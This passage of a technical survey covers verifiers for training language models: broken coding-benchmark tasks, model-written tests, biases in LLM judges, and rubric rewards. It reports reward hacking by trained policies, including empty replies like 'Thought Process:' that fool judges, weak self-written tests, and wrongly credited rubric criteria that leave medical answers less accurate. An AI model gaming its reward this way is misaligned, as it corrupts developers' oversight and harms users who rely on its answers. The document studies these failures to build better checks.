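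After this audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%).

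Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Most of the other problems, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements, make valid patches fail.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) presents a corrected version of the benchmark. It repairs 391 of the 731 tasks and discards 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that automated audits had flagged.

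| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In the largest group of tasks, the problems had little to do with what the tests check. Many of these tasks ran far more tests than they needed, so an unrelated failure or running out of memory could make a correct patch fail.

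When the tests checked for a requirement that the instructions didn't state, the engineers changed the instructions, not the tests. In one task, a program lists the applications on a Mac. The tests require "Sample", but the original instructions led models to report "Sample.app". No model configuration had solved the task before the engineers added to the instructions that the ending should be removed, and all five systems tested afterwards solved it. After engineers revised a flagged task's instructions, a colleague who had not seen the original instructions or the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the tests.

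The team discarded tasks whose tests they found too weak instead of writing new tests, except for one check they added to one task. One of the two final audits also looked only at failed attempts, which can reveal tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. As a last check, Dan and colleagues confirmed that each remaining task's reference patch passes its tests and that an empty patch fails them, but an incomplete patch could still pass.

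Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to look for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the repaired tasks. On 23 tasks, it found a passing patch that was confirmed to be wrong. On another 35, a patch passed but the checks were inconclusive about whether it was correct. The repair seems to have reduced false negatives much more than false positives.

### When models write the tests

Writing better tests by hand for thousands of repositories would take a lot of skilled work, so developers are turning to models. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches from the first attack. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed, any one of which would have made the verifier reject the correct fix. One test for the Django task described earlier expected the function to decode special characters, but the function is meant to encode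 them.

A model judge had to decide whether each test would block its target, but it didn't catch these mistakes reliably. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right. In the run without a check on the reference, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The sample is small and Sonnet 4 is an old model, but newer models still find the job hard.

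Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had current coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches by other agents. To succeed, a test suite had to fail on the old code, pass on the reference, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. GPT-5.6-sol did best but met all four conditions on only 9.21% of tasks, although its tests accepted the reference on 59.29%.

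On average, its tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. If unresolved runs count as errors, this gives a Youden's J of 0.39. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.91% of the wrong patches and accepted 66.76% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.53, but they judged every patch correctly on fewer tasks (7.11%). For training, J is probably more useful than the share of tasks judged perfectly, since a test suite doesn't have to be perfect to provide a signal.

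The labels come from the official tests, which can be wrong. One suite generated for Caddy, a web server, didn't check the order of a list of addresses, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. The issue doesn't specify an order. The same suite required an error message that the issue doesn't mention, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

A model trained to write tests can learn to write weak ones. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model both to fix bugs and to write tests. A test earned a reward if it failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch applied. They never ran the tests on wrong patches during training, so a test that checked only a small part of the fix could earn as much reward as a thorough one.

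Yang and colleagues describe two examples of this. On a Django task, the model's test checked only one of the two places that needed checking, and let a wrong patch through. On a SymPy task, the model's test left out a property that the project's own tests check. The team calls such cases occasional and gives no rate, but warns that the rising reward for writing tests overstated the model's progress.

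The bug-fixing half of the training used the projects' own tests, so these gaps did not affect its rewards. They mattered later, when the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue and used its tests to choose a patch. It solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified this way, but the projects' own tests showed that it had written correct patches for more of the issues.

### Running every new test on both patches

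Rajan mainly recommends settling these questions by running the code wherever possible. A new test should run on both the reference patch and the wrong patch it is supposed to catch.

| Result on the reference | Result on the wrong patch | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Keep the test for further checks |
| Pass | Pass | Rewrite it, since it misses the error |
| Fail | Fail | Discard it, since it also rejects the correct fix |
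| Fail | Pass | Discard it, since it rewards the error and rejects the fix |

Running the test on the reference alone would miss the case in the second row, as in Kimi-Dev. Running it on the wrong patch alone would miss the case in the third row, where a broken test looks like a successful one. Of the 30 wrong approvals by Rajan's model judge, 16 were in the second row and 14 were for tests that failed on the reference.

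The kept tests can still be too strict, because they have only had to accept one correct patch. Yao and colleagues explain that the reference includes details the task leaves open, so tests that a model writes from it may require those details. They instead write tests from the task's text and use the reference only to confirm the expected result. Li and colleagues also rewrite the reference without changing its behavior and drop any test that rejects the new version. Running the tests on several correct patches by different people is a stronger check, where such patches exist.

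The procedure also needs error checks. In one of Rajan's early runs, a script dropped the parts of a patch that didn't apply and tested the rest. In others, the test writer worked from the wrong versions of nearly all the patches. Neither mistake raised an error. The process should stop if a patch doesn't apply in full, and a test that crashes or doesn't run should count as a failure.

With these checks, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's data. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. Rajan also produced working tests for all nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces. The new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks rejected 31 of 437 patches that had passed before. These included the 12 patches already confirmed wrong, but nobody has reviewed the other 19, and some may be valid.

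A reference patch can also conflict with the issue it is meant to fix. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer judged harmless, the policy's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. In these cases, any test that must pass on the reference would enforce the wrong behavior, so someone has to correct or remove the task before adding tests.

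## Using a language model as judge: biases and measured error

When rules and tests can't reliably check an answer, developers often use a language model to grade it. An *LLM judge* can handle wording that the rules don't cover, but its verdict can also depend on factors unrelated to correctness.

### Three uses of a judge

A judge can compare a response with a reference answer, score a response without a reference, or choose the better of two responses.

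| Use | What the judge reads | Verdict | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing with a reference | Question, reference answer, one response | Match or no match | Wording of the response, including openings with no answer after them |
| Scoring without a reference | Question, one response | A score, or right or wrong | Length, tone, formatting, citations, whether the judge wrote the response |
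| Choosing between two | Question, two responses | The better one | All of the above, plus the order of the responses and any labels on them |

RLVR mostly uses the first kind, since it does the same job as a rule-based checker. The second is common for open-ended tasks, often with a rubric. But most tests of judge bias ask the judge to compare two responses, and not all of their results apply when it scores one response at a time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested nine biases in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They note that five of these can't arise when a model scores each response separately, because they depend on the order of the responses or on a label.

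Four biases come up most often:

- *Position bias* is a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt.
- *Verbosity bias* is a tendency to prefer a longer response even if the extra text adds nothing.
- *Self-preference* is a tendency to favor the judge's own responses over equally good ones.
- *Authority bias* is a tendency to trust a response more because it cites a source, whatever the source is worth.

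Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described the first three biases in 2023, when they introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences between pairs of responses. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with people at least 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Many developers then adopted LLM judges.

### How judges changed between 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues reran the tests of CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). Each test makes one change to a prompt and counts how many verdicts change. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the team also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that differed. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed about 15% of its verdicts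 when the responses swapped places and 9% when the prompt stayed the same, so the swap accounts for about 6 percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Worse response padded | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Better response padded | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Invented citation on the worse response | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation on the better response | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
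| Emotional tone on either response | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Worse response labelled with a stronger model's name | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Better response's reasoning broken | 35 | 1 | 2–10 |

The figures are the number of verdicts per 100 that changed, minus those that changed when the judgment was simply repeated. The last row instead counts verdicts that wrongly stayed the same, because breaking the reasoning in the better response makes it the worse one, and the verdict should then change.

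Position bias has nearly disappeared from these five judges, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that it varies widely across judges. They tested 21 models released up to March 2026 on MT-Bench, showing each pair of responses in both orders, and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. If a judge always names a winner, the share of pairs whose verdict depends on the order is at least twice this gap, or at least 16.6% for GPT-5.4.

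Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a position bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, in five judges. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a gap of 12.5 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But Soumik's test used two identical responses and allowed a tie, so a judge only had to detect that they were the same to avoid showing position bias.

A developer can check a judge for position bias by having it compare the same two responses in both orders. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't reveal the bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would give the same verdict every time. Of the 21 models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest position biases, yet both scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts.

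### Why studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues found it in all five of their 2026 judges, but the two teams measured different things.

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict in existing pairs of responses. The highest correlation was 0.0103. This method averages over all pairs, so if extra length helps a response in some pairs and hurts it in others, the effects cancel out. It also can't separate padding from useful detail. The correlations are oddly small, since chance alone would typically produce values of up to about 0.02 with the 2,391 pairs in MT-Bench. The way the team combined the two orders may have pushed the figures towards zero.

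Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pad one response in each of 500 pairs. Padding the worse response hardly affected the 2026 judges, so they did not favor length. Padding the better response switched 10 to 19% of their verdicts to the shorter, worse response. The study counts this penalty for padding as verbosity bias, although the term originally meant a preference for longer responses. Of the seven judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly had that preference.

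The penalty for padding may be partly fair, because both responses in these pairs reach the correct answer and differ mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. But the judges were prompted to ignore length.

Soumik used a third method, testing judges on 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges included all five models, and Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in their study. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the method rather than the choice of judges.

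Changing the length of one response while keeping its content fixed is the more informative test, provided it is done for both better and worse responses. CALM originally padded only the worse response, which would have missed the penalty for length.

### Tone, citations and formatting

Emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 judges. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The same change to the worse response made almost no difference. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewrites may also have made the responses less clear, and nobody checked them by hand.

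Authority bias has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favored responses with a citation. GPT-4o and all the 2026 judges favored responses without one. For the median 2026 judge, adding a citation to the better response cut accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse response raised it to 89%. All the citations were invented, and some were absurd, such as one in which Nelson Mandela praises the "metaphor" in a response about a bird leaving its nest. It is reasonable to distrust such a source, so only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are biased.

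Fewer studies have examined formatting. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bold type and bullet points. Scored the same way as for length, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

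Cheaper judges can bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, which makes them attractive for training. But all eight had a position bias, which changed 8 to 24 of every 100 verdicts. Their probabilities also often moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. If a developer uses the probability as the reward, these shifts affect training too.

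### Self-preference in both directions

A strong model may choose its own response because that response is better. To separate quality from bias, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared responses of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored every response from 0 to 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

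Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained its own response, in both orders. Its self-preference score is how often it chose its own response both times, minus a baseline, which is how often it chose a given response both times in pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.23. Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored those of others, and three had scores close to zero.

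Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to cancel a judge's general preferences, such as for a certain style, but it removes less than they suggest. It counts each pair of other models' responses in both directions, so it reflects only how often the judge makes a firm choice. A judge that prefers markdown and also writes a lot of it would still appear to favor itself. The scores show that judges treat their own responses differently, but not that they recognize them as their own.

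The cause may not matter much for training, since a judge that comes from the same model as the policy may reward the policy's tendencies either way. The results do rule out using the same correction for every model, because the direction of the bias differs between them.

### Judges that accept a reply with no answer

The most serious error arises in the use closest to RLVR, comparing a response with a reference answer. The judge can accept a response that contains no answer at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step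 by step." to another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

To see how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten replies without content on five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of these contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to label the results. The researchers prompted the general models to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

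| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained as a judge) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
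| Multi-sub RM (trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on one general set but 28.2% on past AIME problems. General-Verifier rejected the reply "Solution" almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems.

Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance, and false positives rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. When the team removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove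 it. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and there the judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Blocking the ten replies wouldn't be enough either. The team searched a large collection of text for similar phrases and found one, "Let's do this step by step.", that GPT-4o accepted as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

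An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed any of this. On 500 normal responses, Cohen's kappa for agreement with human labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Those responses contained real attempts at an answer, as a policy's do at the start of training.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge to reject such replies. To the 160,000 labelled examples behind Multi-sub RM, they added 20,000 examples labelled as wrong, each containing only the first sentence of a step-by-step answer by GPT-4o-mini. The added examples included none of the ten test replies. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on the test replies and a maximum of 2.9%. Its agreement with human labels was 0.90, so it had not just become more likely to reject any answer.

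Most of the difference from general models comes from the original 160,000 examples, since Multi-sub RM was already down to 1.1%. The added openings mainly helped where the judge was still weak, such as "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. Gupta and Joshi point out that the team tested the new judge only on fixed replies and never used it as the reward in a training run.

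Nobody seems to have published the same test on the frontier models of 2026. These models are better than older ones at telling correct from incorrect answers in normal responses. Norman and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs labelled for correctness, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o chose the correct response in 66.7% of pairs, GPT-5.4-mini in 69.6%, GPT-5.4 in 81.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.4%. But Qwen2.5-72B also did well on normal responses, so high accuracy does not show that a new judge would reject a response consisting only of a colon. Testing for this takes little effort and needs no labels, so it makes sense to repeat the test for each new judge, prompt and dataset.

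A judge's ranking also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they are based on correctness. The JudgeBench ranking is the relevant one for RLVR.

### Judges that reject correct answers

Judges also reject correct responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong responses on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.50. They also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. The wrong responses in the AceMath test were deliberately corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

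When the judge gives a score, a developer can partly control the balance between false positives and false negatives by changing the passing mark. A lower mark accepts more correct responses but also more wrong ones. With a yes-or-no judge, changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Many of the biases in recent judges could also cause false negatives. If the penalties for padding, tone and citations also apply when a judge scores a single response, a correct response could lose its reward because of how it is written.

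### Why adding judges helps less than expected

A majority vote would remove most judges' mistakes if they were independent, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that they were not. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The paper expresses the overlap as a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\varphi$, it is

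$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. Three judges with the same average correlation would already give 1.68, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.56.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of using several judges. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of wrong responses. In the correlated case, 10% of wrong responses fool every judge, perhaps because they open confidently. On the other 90%, each judge errs independently 11.1% of the time, which brings its total to 20%.

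| Judges voting | Wrong responses accepted, independent errors | Wrong responses accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

In this example, shared errors keep the error rate at or above 10%, however many judges vote. The correlation between two judges' errors here is 0.44, close to the measured average. Voting removes scattered errors but keeps systematic ones, which are the ones a policy might learn to exploit.

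Using judges from different companies doesn't make them independent. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a prompt change that flipped one 2026 judge's verdict also flipped a second judge's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first verdict stayed the same. For emotional tone, the figures were 81% and 10%.

Weighting the votes to allow for shared errors has had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study weighting beat a simple majority on most benchmarks and blocked two of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies. In the study of nine judges, however, combining the votes in other ways closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined verdict as a reward in training. A checker that works differently, such as a rule that rejects any response without a final answer, would catch empty replies that a whole panel might accept.

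## Grading open-ended work with rubrics

A request for medical advice has no single reference answer. A judge can give a response an overall score, but then it has to decide what a good response should contain. A *rubric* specifies this in a list of criteria written for that request. The judge checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the training code combines the verdicts into a reward.

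### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Most developers can't afford that much expert time, so they usually have a language model write the rubrics.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. The model saw a reference answer to each prompt and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Each label has a weight $w_j$. If $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

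$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With a single criterion, such as "the final answer is correct", this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is risky. A response might calculate the 780 correctly and recommend giving all of it, without warning of the risk.

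| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No |
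| Explains what the blood results mean | 0.3 | Yes |

The response earns 2.0 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.38. Gupta and Joshi describe two ways this can go wrong: wrong verdicts and misspecified criteria. The judge might credit the fourth criterion because of the calculation, although the response never mentions a lower dose, and this would raise the reward to 0.51. Or the rubric might leave out something important. A response that met all seven criteria but also recommended a dangerous dose of another drug would get the full reward of 1, even from a perfect judge.

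Even an error this small matters in GRPO. If eight rollouts all deserve 0.38 and the judge wrongly gives one of them 0.51, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the other seven had scored 0.

The formula also lets good points make up for bad ones, so the unsafe answer still earns more than a third of the reward. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10, but an unsafe response can still earn credit by meeting enough of the other criteria.

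Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This trained better policies overall than fixed weights did, but a single score makes it harder to see which criterion caused a given reward.

### Rubrics written with and without reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others. In the three runs with rubrics, the judge used the rubric to give each response a single overall score.

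| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer did no better than the reference answer alone. The choice of model also mattered, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references reached 34.2%. The top results are too close to show that model-written rubrics are better than physician-written ones.

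These scores may overstate the improvement in medical advice. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the paper's main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that learned to suit GPT-4o-mini would score better in both. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the team also found a relative gain of up to 7% over the judge's unaided scores. Learning to suit the judge is a less likely explanation for that gain, because the questions have fixed answers.

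### How well judges apply a single criterion

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on one criterion at a time. They collected 3,486 response-criterion pairs on which four strong judges had disagreed when grading all the criteria together. If the four agreed after looking at the criterion separately, the pair went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed the arguments, and the pair went into the hard set if both models agreed.

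The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing gives 50%. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | J on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
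| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | – | – |

The hard set exaggerates how often judges fail in ordinary use, because it contains only disputed criteria. It also favors o3, one of the two models used to label it. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160 from both sets, so small differences between the top judges mean little. But the judges' scores vary enough to show that the choice of judge matters.

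A judge's score also depends on how the developer runs it. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded each criterion in a separate call and 70.4% when it graded the whole list at once. It gave reasons in both setups, and without them each score fell by about 7 points. Separate calls take more compute, though, and many training runs grade the whole list in one call.

People don't agree on every criterion either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each pair of a response and a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria), ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard judge, scored 0.709 against physicians,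 so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

This limits how well any judge can score against such labels. Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of pairs when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). Supplying the missing details should reduce disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas could trace only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to ambiguous or incomplete prompts.

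### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy trains against such judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with model-written rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

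Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Their scores were closer when measured against human medical experts, with a macro-F1 of 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

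| Training judge | Domain | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training came from the weak judge giving credit wrongly. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

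Some new credits would appear even without learning, because a judge can change its verdict on a borderline criterion from one check to the next. Once real progress slows, these changes make up more of the new credits and push the share up. But random changes in both directions would not raise the total reward, and GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had peaked.

Training with the weak judge was still better than no training. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 grading, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

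Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a compound criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent many of these errors, though the team did not test this.

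They also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. At each check, the policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The team then measures how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $x$ the prompt, $C$ the rubric and $y$ a response written with the rubric in view. The closer $\Delta$ is to zero, the more closely the policy's writing without the rubric matches its writing with it. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. $\Delta$ also peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's reward gave no sign of that peak.

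### A better judge does not mend a bad rubric

Even the policy trained with the strong judge got worse in ways that the rubrics did not cover. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its final medical responses with those of the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the responses changed.

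| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy learned to include more, and its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those that check for errors or unwanted content (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

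For the same prompt, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

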